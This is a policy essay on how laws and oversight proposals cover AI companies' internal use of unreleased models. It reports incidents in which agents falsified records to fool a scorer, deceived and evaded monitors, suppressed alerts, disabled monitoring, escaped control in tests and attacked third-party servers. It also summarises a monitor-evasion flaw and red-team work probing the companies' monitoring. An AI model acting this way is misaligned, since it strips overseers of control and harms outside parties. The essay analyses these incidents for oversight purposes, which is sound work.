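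A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is more relevant to internal use. Its stricter security standard, ASL-3, already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for foreign states. Anthropic says it widened this exception to cover sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the exception left out a large part of the problem, because employees with technical skill and legitimate access are among the hardest threats for any AI company to stop.

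The developers mainly reply that they can't write good rules for models that don't exist yet. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document", and Anthropic (2026) describes its February rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. They have a point, since a rule written in 2023 would probably not have anticipated hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board. Anthropic also argues that its earlier, more rigid policy relied on predicting which tests and safeguards would be appropriate, and that it can't yet do this in much detail.

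The need to adapt justifies changing the rules, but not at the last minute or without explanation. Anthropic publishes old versions of its framework, half of them with the changes marked, so outsiders can at least work out what it has removed. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, along with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. It also presents the changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

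For a product, 30 days may be soon enough, because customers and journalists will notice a risky release anyway. But an internal agent could do a lot of work under a weaker rule before anyone outside the company learned that the rule had changed. A company could avoid this by publishing any loosening of its rules for internal use before it took effect, except for details that would help an attacker. The company could still adapt to new evidence, but it would have to defend the change before benefiting from it.

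## What does the law require of internal use?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on them confidentially to the state. None of these laws requires a company to get approval before its staff start using a new model, or to tell the public that an unreleased model exists. The European Union's AI Act may require more, but it is unclear whether it covers models that a company uses only internally.

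### Which companies and models do the state laws cover?

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day, but some of its duties begin a year later.

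All three apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company could therefore start using a model internally after 0.9 × 10^26 calculations, then push it over the threshold by training it further on the company's own code.

A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Stix and colleagues assume, a model that took 2 × 10^26 calculations to train in January 2026 could be matched a year later by an equally capable one that took only about 0.7 × 10^26, which the laws would not cover. The California Department of Technology invites comments on the definition on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page and must make its first recommendations by January 2027.

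Most duties on internal use apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This test works poorly for internal deployment because a company that keeps its models to itself earns nothing from selling them. A developer like Safe Superintelligence, which plans no early releases, could stay below the threshold for years.

All three laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when that access is mainly for testing. Under this definition, Anthropic had not deployed Claude Mythos Preview when its staff began using it in February 2026.

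The laws are mainly about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
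- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, so it clearly includes internal use. But it may not cover some internal dangers. Executives who used a secret model to gain power would be overseeing it themselves, so their scheme might not qualify. Sabotage of a successor model's training would qualify only if it created a foreseeable risk of one of the listed harms.

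### Public reports for releases, confidential reports for internal use

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a frontier model, so a model used only inside the company doesn't require one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

The main public document on internal use is the company's safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights and how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

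California left the content of these policies to the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, says the bill takes "a very light-touch approach" and sets no particular standards. A company can comply by adopting a weak policy, but it then has to follow that policy or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

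California's requirement covers any catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only for that one risk, so it may also need to include the company's separate measures against insider threats. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the framework within 30 days, with reasons, which the law already requires.

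The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covered, concerned the provision on following one's own framework. A watchdog could accuse OpenAI because the company had released the model and published its test results. An outsider would have found it very hard to make the same accusation about an internal model.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, they send it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through a secure portal on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and can choose a different schedule just by informing the office in writing. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act,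 the state must agree to the new schedule.

A company must summarise "any assessment", but this does not quite oblige it to make one every three months. If its framework calls for a new assessment once a year, it could arguably have nothing to send in between. Officials also get only the summary, without the test results behind it.

The public can't request these summaries, because all three states exempt them from their freedom of information laws. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments for internal models. The Assembly committee lists the removal of that requirement among changes that lawmakers made to satisfy the bill's opponents. The Legislature gave another reason in the act itself, saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

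That is a good reason to keep the details of a company's defences secret, but not to hide that an unreleased model exists or roughly how many employees use it.

### Incidents, audits and whistleblowers

The laws differ more in how the states find out about problems and what they can do about them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
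| Must large developers register? | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

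The deadlines apply to a "critical safety incident". The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government copied an unreleased model and no one was hurt, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft. The Assembly committee's analysis confirms that lawmakers narrowed some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm.

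The definition that best fits internal use covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. It doesn't apply if the deception happens in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counted. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records, but when they gave a reason, it was to fool an automated scorer. They were also in a test, though it was designed to measure hacking, not deception.

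Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the part of the law that includes the framework and internal-use summary requirements. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. The company chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. California dropped a plan to require similar audits starting in 2030.

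California and Illinois protect employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these rules cover only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer with other duties who sees a coding agent disable a monitor may not be covered.

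Other employees in California must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them. The Illinois General Assembly amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. This broader protection is an improvement for internal use, because the people who notice an agent misbehaving are often those who work with it, not those in charge of risk.

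### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a memorandum in which Pistillo argues that the Act still covers most internal use. The argument depends on the Act's distinction between a general-purpose AI model and an AI system. A system is what a company builds around a model so that people can use it, such as a coding agent with access to the company's files.

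The Act applies to developers that put an AI system into service in the EU, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". A developer that gives its staff in Dublin a coding agent built on an unreleased model seems to meet that definition.

Pistillo suggests other ways to reach the same result. A developer with European staff could count as a "deployer", the Act's word for someone who uses an AI system professionally. The Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output, so it might cover an agent that runs in California and sends its work to Dublin. A company might also place a system "on the market" by using it in its own business. This last reading seems the weakest, because it stretches the ordinary meaning of "market".

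#### The research exemptions

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system into service or places it on the market. The exemption no longer applies once the company's staff rely on the system for real work, because the company has then put it into service.

A separate exemption covers systems and models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. AI developers do a lot of research, so a broad reading would exempt much of their internal use. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly because the Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. On that reading, a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would be exempt, but an agent that helps build the next commercial model would not.

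Since the Act doesn't define scientific research, Pistillo borrows a definition from EU chemicals law, where the term refers to small-scale work under controlled conditions. The European Commission could choose a broader definition that included very large projects, such as CERN's particle physics experiments. Even then, a company would struggle to show that an agent its engineers use every day has no commercial purpose.

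#### Models that never reach the market

The case that the Act covers internal use is weaker for models than for systems. This matters because the Act's rules for the most advanced AI are mostly about models. They apply to developers that place a general-purpose model "on the market", and the Act's provision on scope doesn't mention putting a model into service. Read literally, these rules don't cover a model that stays inside the company.

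Pistillo points to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under it, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Employees can't do much with a model without such a system, so the Act would cover nearly all serious internal use.

However, recitals guide the interpretation of a law and can't create duties by themselves. Recital 97 also contains an exemption for a developer's own model, if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which should always remain subject to the relevant rules. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, so the most advanced internal models probably couldn't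 use the exemption.

Pistillo's reading seems better than the literal one, at least for agents that staff in Europe use for commercial work. A company could still make a respectable argument against it.

#### The Code of Practice and enforcement

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show how they comply with the Act. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must assess and reduce systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. They must re-evaluate a model when its computing power or permissions change enough, and update their report on it when its abilities change materially, for example because it gained new tools. They must also report serious incidents, even if they never release the model.

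These triggers suit internal use much better than a quarterly deadline, because the danger of an internal agent often comes from new permissions. But each company defines its own risk levels and decides which changes are material, so a company that gives an agent one small permission a week might never judge any of the changes material.

Kwon and Casper think European regulators would receive a detailed Model Report only for models on the market, and would mostly see a company's general framework for internal ones. That view is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, which matches Pistillo's. If building a model into an internal system places it on the market, the developer must submit a Model Report for it. If it doesn't, most of the Code may not apply to that model.

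The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission the power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not seem to have enforced them against purely internal use yet, so it is unclear which reading it would defend in court.

### How the laws would apply to one unreleased model

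Suppose a company in San Francisco has annual revenue of $2 billion and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 calculations. From 1 February to 31 May 2027, 2,000 employees use the model to write code and run experiments. Most of them are in California, but 200 work in New York, 50 in Chicago and 100 in Dublin. The company then switches to a better model and never releases the old one.

| | What the company files | When | Main uncertainty |
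|---|---|---|---|
| California | A summary of any internal-use risk assessment, with the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | When the three months begin |
| New York | A registration statement and the same kind of summary, with the Department of Financial Services | Statement before operating the model there; summary every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise | Whether a model "operates" in New York if only its users are there |
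| Illinois | A registration statement and the same kind of summary, with the state's emergency management agency | As in New York, but the statement needs renewing every year | Whether summaries are due in 2027 |
| European Union | A notice to the Commission, and a Model Report if the company has signed the Code | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model meets the threshold; Model Report before internal use, on Pistillo's reading | Whether internal use counts at all |

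In California, the company should already have a framework that covers internal use, and it must follow that framework when it decides to give 2,000 people access. If its reporting periods match calendar quarters, it sends one summary at the end of March and the next at the end of June, a month after staff have stopped using the model. If it has told the state that it will report every six months, even the first summary could arrive after staff have stopped using the model. The law allows a six-month schedule as long as it is "reasonable", but does not define that term.

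New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If the company's servers are in Texas, it could argue that the model operates there, even though 200 people in New York send it instructions. The state's best reply is that the law covers models that operate even "in part" in New York. A cautious company would register, because failing to do so costs $1,000 a day and the form is easy to complete. The required information is mainly owners, addresses and contacts, and nothing on the law's list requires the company to mention this model.

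It is unclear when Illinois's requirement to send internal-use summaries takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives 2027 for registration and whistleblower rules and 2028 for frameworks and audits. That requirement is in the same section as the framework and audits but has no later date of its own. Read literally, it starts in 2027, before the company needs an Illinois framework to base its assessments on. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the summaries as due every three months or on a schedule the agency accepts. The safest course would be to send Illinois the summary written for California.

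In Europe, the answer depends mostly on the 100 employees in Dublin. Because of them, the company has probably put a system into service for its own use, and writing code for commercial products is not purely scientific research. If the company didn't have those employees, a regulator would have to rely on the model's output reaching people in the EU, which is a weaker basis for a case about internal use.

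Suppose that on 10 March the company discovers that an agent has hidden its actions from a monitor in order to keep working. If this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must report it to New York and Illinois by 13 March and to California by 25 March. If the company concludes that the agent was only trying to finish a coding task and could never have caused a catastrophe, it does not have to report the incident to any of the three states. Because the company makes that judgement first, officials may never learn of the incident.

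If nothing goes wrong, the public in all three states would learn nothing specific about the model. California and New York require the framework to be public, but a framework can describe how a company handles internal models without listing them.

### Have newer laws closed the gaps?

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the regulation of internal deployment. The rules often don't make clear which internal uses they cover, they rely on checks at fixed points while internal systems keep changing, and regulators lack information about what is happening. Their analysis included SB 53 and the RAISE Act but came before the Illinois law, so that law is a test of whether legislators had found better answers.

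Kwon and Casper's main complaint about the American laws is that "extensively" is undefined, and Illinois copied the word without defining it. This matters less than they suggest, because the word affects only when a company must review its assessments before widening internal use. The duties to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries have no such condition, so a company can't escape them by calling its use limited. New York's new office can write detailed rules, so the state could still settle the meaning.

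Illinois did little about fixed checkpoints either. Its summaries are quarterly, as in the other states, and its audits are only yearly. In the hypothetical case, the company could connect the model to its training systems in April and retire it in May without any new filing. Under all three laws, companies must explain when they consider a model "substantially modified", but this matters for public transparency reports, which are required when a model is released. The EU's Code remains the best attempt to solve this problem, if it applies.

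The newer laws have made the most progress in getting information to regulators. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information about a company's models to establish that a law applies, but can demand it only once the law does apply. Registration in New York and Illinois partly solves this problem because it covers every large developer that builds or operates a frontier model in the state, including those that don't release one. Officials can use it to identify which companies to ask, but not to work out what to ask about.

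Illinois's audits could narrow this gap further from 2028, since Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify what companies told the states. An auditor with unredacted documents could notice that a company had described a heavily used agent as a small experiment. But the audit tests whether the company followed the law and its own framework, not whether its internal models are safe, so a company with a vague framework could get a clean report. The auditor also sees the relevant documents after the fact, so an agent could work for a year before anyone outside the company checked them.

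### Proposals in Congress

No federal law covers internal use. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The proposals would probably affect internal use differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A company could avoid that check by keeping the model internal, so the act might encourage longer internal use. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a company would have no new standard to meet before its staff used a model.

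The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would intervene most in companies' internal work. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could presumably see unreleased models. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that applied before release, a company whose test agents attacked someone else's servers could not defend itself by saying it had never offered the model to customers. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

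The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older federal bill that senators introduced in September 2025, would have let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights. But the bill's definitions limited its ban on non-compliant deployment to models that left the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could have used a powerful internal model for years in breach of the bill without anyone detecting it.

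### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over conduct almost entirely before release. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint centres on the Hugging Face attack and relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The report does not mention a claim under SB 53.

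The older laws are attractive to the state because they don't depend on what "deploy" means. Bonta's complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), accuses OpenAI of having "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" that cheat, deceive monitors and attack third parties. Bonta argues that working on such models without adequate safeguards endangers the public, whether or not customers can use them. He also cites OpenAI's October report that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

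The state also alleges that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it worked. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control in tests, but had made only 27 of them public. SB 53 would not necessarily have required OpenAI to disclose the others, even confidentially, because losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured.

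The two kinds of law also offer different remedies. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match that $1 million. But Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, which could matter far more to the company than a fine.

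OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson says that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic, Google and Meta had similar but smaller incidents, so OpenAI's complaint about whom the state chose to sue is fair. However, it is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate.

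The court has not ruled on any of these allegations. If it accepts the public nuisance claim, California could act against dangerous internal testing that does not meet SB 53's definitions of catastrophe, and other developers would have to consider the risk of such action before their next experiment. If it rejects the claim, the state may have to show that a company lied or broke its own framework, which is difficult when the company holds most of the evidence.

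## How could outsiders check internal use?

Outsiders can ask a company to describe how it uses its own models, or they can inspect that use themselves. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators in. Researchers call this an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. It is the most promising way to check internal use because it relies least on the company's own account, but the evaluators can't order a company to stop using a model.

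The main proposals work as follows.

| Proposal | Who supplies what to whom | When | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight board | A company team sends test results to an independent board | Before internal use | The board can refuse or restrict use |
| Standard disclosures | The company gives summaries to the public and details to regulators or trusted outsiders | After major changes, and at least every 90 days | Nothing automatic |
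| Internal use risk report | The company sends a regulator its argument that internal use is safe | Within 14 days of a change that undermines the last report, and at least quarterly | The regulator uses whatever powers it has |
| Embedded assessment | The company gives evaluators access, and they publish what they find | Continuously, with a public report at least quarterly | Evaluators go to a senior employee, then to the board |

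### A board that decides before staff get the model

Stix and colleagues propose that a team of employees test a model before the company uses it internally, including for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend), and set up technical limits on its use. An independent board would then read the team's report and decide whether staff could use the model.

If the board agreed, it would also write a policy on who could use the model and for what. Security researchers with clearance might get full access and sales staff none. The policy would cover AI systems that use other AI systems, and access would narrow as models became more capable. The board could then review usage daily, audit permissions after a near miss, and have software lock out anyone who broke the rules.

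The company would also write a system card before internal use began. Employees with access to the model would get the card, since they may not know what the model can do. If national security were at stake, a government agency would get it too. The public would get only an outline of the safety process, because Stix and colleagues worry that more detail would encourage competitors to race.

Of the four proposals, only this one lets someone outside management stop internal use before it starts. However, the board's power depends on how well it is protected from the people it overrules. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this and point to OpenAI's previous board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and lost most of its members when he returned days later.

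Stix and colleagues suggest that government officials could sit on the board instead of independent experts once models become a matter of national security. A company would find officials harder to dismiss. But Stix and colleagues also want tests of whether a model would help someone carry out a coup, and officials who learn early about a secret model are among the people who might attempt one. A board with both officials and independent experts would probably be safer than one with only either group.

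A board would also struggle to approve every version of a model that changes weekly. It would have to approve a range of versions instead, such as all those with the same permissions and similar test results.

### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose a standard set of questions for developers in four categories:

- **Capabilities.** Is the internal model a variant of a public one? What share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to it?
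- **Usage.** Do agents typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- **Safety measures.** Has the company tested whether the model can consistently fool its monitors?
- **Governance.** Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? Which uses does the company forbid?

The questions about usage seem the most valuable. If a company reported that its agents now run for days instead of minutes, and that experts review half as many changes to its training process, outsiders would learn a lot about the risk and almost nothing a competitor could copy. Benchmark scores, which Charnock and colleagues also want, will be less informative because the best models may already be near the maximum on some tests.

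The company would supply the answers, and a worrying one would not necessarily lead to any action. But the answers would at least be on record, so an employee who knew that one was false could say so, and an evaluator who later got access would have specific claims to check.

### Risk reports for regulators

Delaney and colleagues propose an internal use risk report in which a company would make a safety case for its riskiest internal model, rather than just answer questions. The case would cover both misbehaviour by the model and misuse by insiders. For each danger, the company would present evidence on means, motive and opportunity. The table gives some of their suggested indicators.

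| | Misbehaving model | Malicious insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Share of the company's real engineering tasks it can do; how much it can reason without writing its reasoning down | How much more it helps with weapons or hacking than public models do |
| Motive | What it does when it seems to be unobserved; past cheating | Background checks; security violations; number of people flagged as a concern |
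| Opportunity | Its permissions; the share of known bad actions that monitors catch | Number of people who can reach the weights or a helpful-only model; logging of their use |

The company would give the regulator the evidence about insiders in a separate confidential annex. It would also have to give the strongest arguments against its conclusion and explain why it left out any of the suggested evidence. These are good rules because a company writing its own safety case will otherwise tend to choose the evidence that suits it.

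The weakest part of the proposal is its standard for acceptable risk. A company would have to show that its internal use doesn't add meaningfully to the risk from AI that is already public. That makes sense when an employee who wants help with a weapon could use a public model instead. But as public models become more dangerous, the same internal risk becomes easier to excuse. It is also a poor standard for sabotage, since a public model can't reach the company's training runs.

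Delaney and colleagues expect the argument that a model isn't capable of serious harm to fail first as models improve. Companies would then rely more on controls, and eventually on evidence that the model isn't inclined to do harm. But inclination is harder to measure than capability or the strength of controls, and a model may behave well in response to signs that it is being tested.

A report can also arrive up to 14 days after the change that triggered it, and staff may have used the model heavily by then. Adding a single new tool doesn't trigger a report, but the quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up.

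Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered an unreleased model, is the closest existing example. Regulators who receive such a report still have to judge whether it is right, and Delaney and colleagues concede that its value depends on regulators' ability to do so.

### How an embedded assessment would work

Outside testers can find weaknesses that a questionnaire would miss because the company doesn't know about them. In March 2026, a METR researcher testing Anthropic's monitoring found that changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as though it came from a different program, so the monitors mostly ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

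*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) sets out seven choices that a developer and its evaluators have to make, and recommends a minimum for each.

| Choice | Options | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Anything from one system to the whole company | Monitoring of agents, their permissions and containment, and the alignment of models |
| Sources of information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
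| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the company likes, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | An agreement on all four before work starts |
| Publication | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly |
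| Escalation | Nobody, a senior employee, the board or a government | A named senior employee, then the board |

Evaluators could check monitoring by running agents through the live system to see which actions it misses and whether alarms reach a reviewer in time to prevent harm. They could check containment by telling a capable model to break out of one of the company's sandboxes, then measuring how long an escape goes unnoticed.

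Alignment is harder to check. A model may show signs of deception halfway through training and then stop showing them, either because it has improved or because it has learned to hide them. Evaluators would therefore test snapshots saved during training as well as the finished model. They would also look for training tasks that reward cheating, and ask the company's researchers whether their current methods will still work in three, six and twelve months.

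The company would grant requests for relevant information by default and explain any refusal, because evaluators can't predict what they will need. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI and spent six.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have continuous access because internal systems change too quickly for occasional visits to provide much assurance. Continuous access would also achieve some of what surprise inspections do, since a company couldn't prepare for the arrival of evaluators who already worked there. Where evaluators are too scarce, Charnock and colleagues would accept repeated visits only as a temporary substitute, with extra visits after events such as a large jump in a model's abilities.

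Evaluators would control what their report says. The company could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Some companies might want the right to block publication altogether. Charnock and colleagues think granting it could attract reluctant companies, but the public would then learn only that a review had taken place.

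A bad finding would go to a senior employee formally responsible for it, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The company would publish which recommendations it accepted, how it would carry them out, and why it rejected the rest. Evaluators could take a serious or unresolved problem to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

This is the least convincing part of the design, because every step in the recommended minimum ends with someone in the company's own governance. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to go to a government in serious cases, but they treat this as an extension to the minimum because it might deter companies from volunteering. Until that extension is in place, the main penalty for ignoring a finding is that the public can read about it.

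### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised and done

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay about slowing the growth of AI abilities, Anthropic's chief executive promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. According to Charnock and colleagues, they are to have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as its internal risk teams.

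Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access too. Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei's commitment as continuous. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not commit to this.

Amodei calls the evaluators' access "ongoing", while Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) calls it "permanent". The difference matters because a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Amodei seems to see the problem, since he wants governments to require other leading developers to grant the same access. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators with employee-like access, according to the list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

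Evaluators had completed several projects inside the two companies by December 2026. The March test at Anthropic and the summer investigation at OpenAI came before the commitments. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, two researchers with deep access spent three weeks looking for ways around the monitoring and found several. METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic the same month.

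These projects show that companies can host outsiders without disaster and that outsiders find things. They do not yet meet the recommended minimum of a permanent team that publishes every quarter. A first quarterly report would not be due until mid-December, counting from the September commitments, so it is too early to accuse either company of breaking its word.

The October publications show two problems that a permanent team would face. METR's report on OpenAI described the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, three months earlier, and OpenAI had since extended it. Redactions removed most of the best evidence from the study of Anthropic's research. Amodei's terms allow a company to redact commercially sensitive information, which is a narrowly worded right, but in a study of how AI speeds up research it could cover nearly everything of interest.

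The other proposals have made less progress. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee resembles the board that Stix and colleagues want, but its power over internal use is uncertain. Some states require confidential summaries of internal risk, though with much less detail than Delaney and colleagues recommend.

### Nuclear plants, banks and dangerous germs

Supporters of these proposals often point out that other industries already accept inspectors. Charnock and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two at every nuclear power plant. Inspectors who are there every day learn what normal operation looks like and can spot departures from it. The same should be true at AI developers, but what inspectors learn will become outdated faster, because a developer can replace its main agent in a month, while a reactor keeps much the same design for decades.

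Resident inspectors also work for an agency that can order a plant to shut down, a power METR lacks. International nuclear inspectors are more like evaluators invited into an AI company, since they visit agreed locations, and the host country must consent to each inspector and can have someone accompany them. But they can detect missing nuclear material by measuring what is there. AI evaluators can't detect copied model weights this way, because copying leaves the original in place.

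Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and this is the better analogy. The US bank regulator keeps staff permanently inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Supervisors can't approve each trade because a bank's positions change by the hour, so they examine the systems that limit what traders can do. AI evaluators could similarly check how a company grants permissions to agents instead of approving every agent. Some senior bank examiners must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised, which would be a sensible rule for AI evaluators too.

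Banking also shows that on-site access isn't enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Evaluators who rely on a company's invitation, without the supervisors' legal powers, would find it even harder to insist on fixes.

American laboratories must register before they hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and must have plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. These rules apply even if the laboratory never sells anything. AI laws that depend on release have no equivalent. A similar rule for AI would have to depend on test results or computing power rather than a list of named dangers, because developers often find out what a model can do only after training it.

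Stix and colleagues also examine chemicals and pesticides. A manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical without the usual notice has to tell the US environmental regulator the maximum quantity it will make and how many people may be exposed. An AI company could similarly cap the number of employees and agents using a new model until it had evidence from that group. The cap would limit the damage from an early failure, but it wouldn't show that wider use was safe, as Anthropic learned from Mythos Preview.

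Unlike the products of these industries, an internal model can change several times between inspections, so a licence that a regulator grants once and reviews years later would be nearly useless. Methods for continuously examining a company's controls, like those bank supervisors use, are the most likely to transfer.

### Objections from companies

Companies worry most about trade secrets, because evaluators who work in an office will overhear conversations and see systems unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, separate rooms, checks on any notes that leave the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. The waiting period is a strong reply to the concern, since a long enough one might make an evaluator less of a risk than the company's own researchers, some of whom can join a competitor immediately after resigning.

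Security is partly a reason to embed evaluators in the company. Remote evaluators need login details that work over the internet, which attackers can steal, whereas on-site evaluators can use the company's own protected machines. But on-site evaluators also learn where the defences are weak, so the company has to vet them as carefully as it would vet employees in the same position.

The burden on companies seems modest next to the damage from an incident like the Hugging Face attack. The shortage of evaluators is a more serious problem. Charnock and colleagues say that assessing alignment methods takes expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's. Developers want to hire the same people and can pay them far more. Waiting periods would make the job even less attractive. Charnock and colleagues hope that demand will create more evaluators, but for the next year or two, a company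 that formally grants continuous access may have only a very small team using it.

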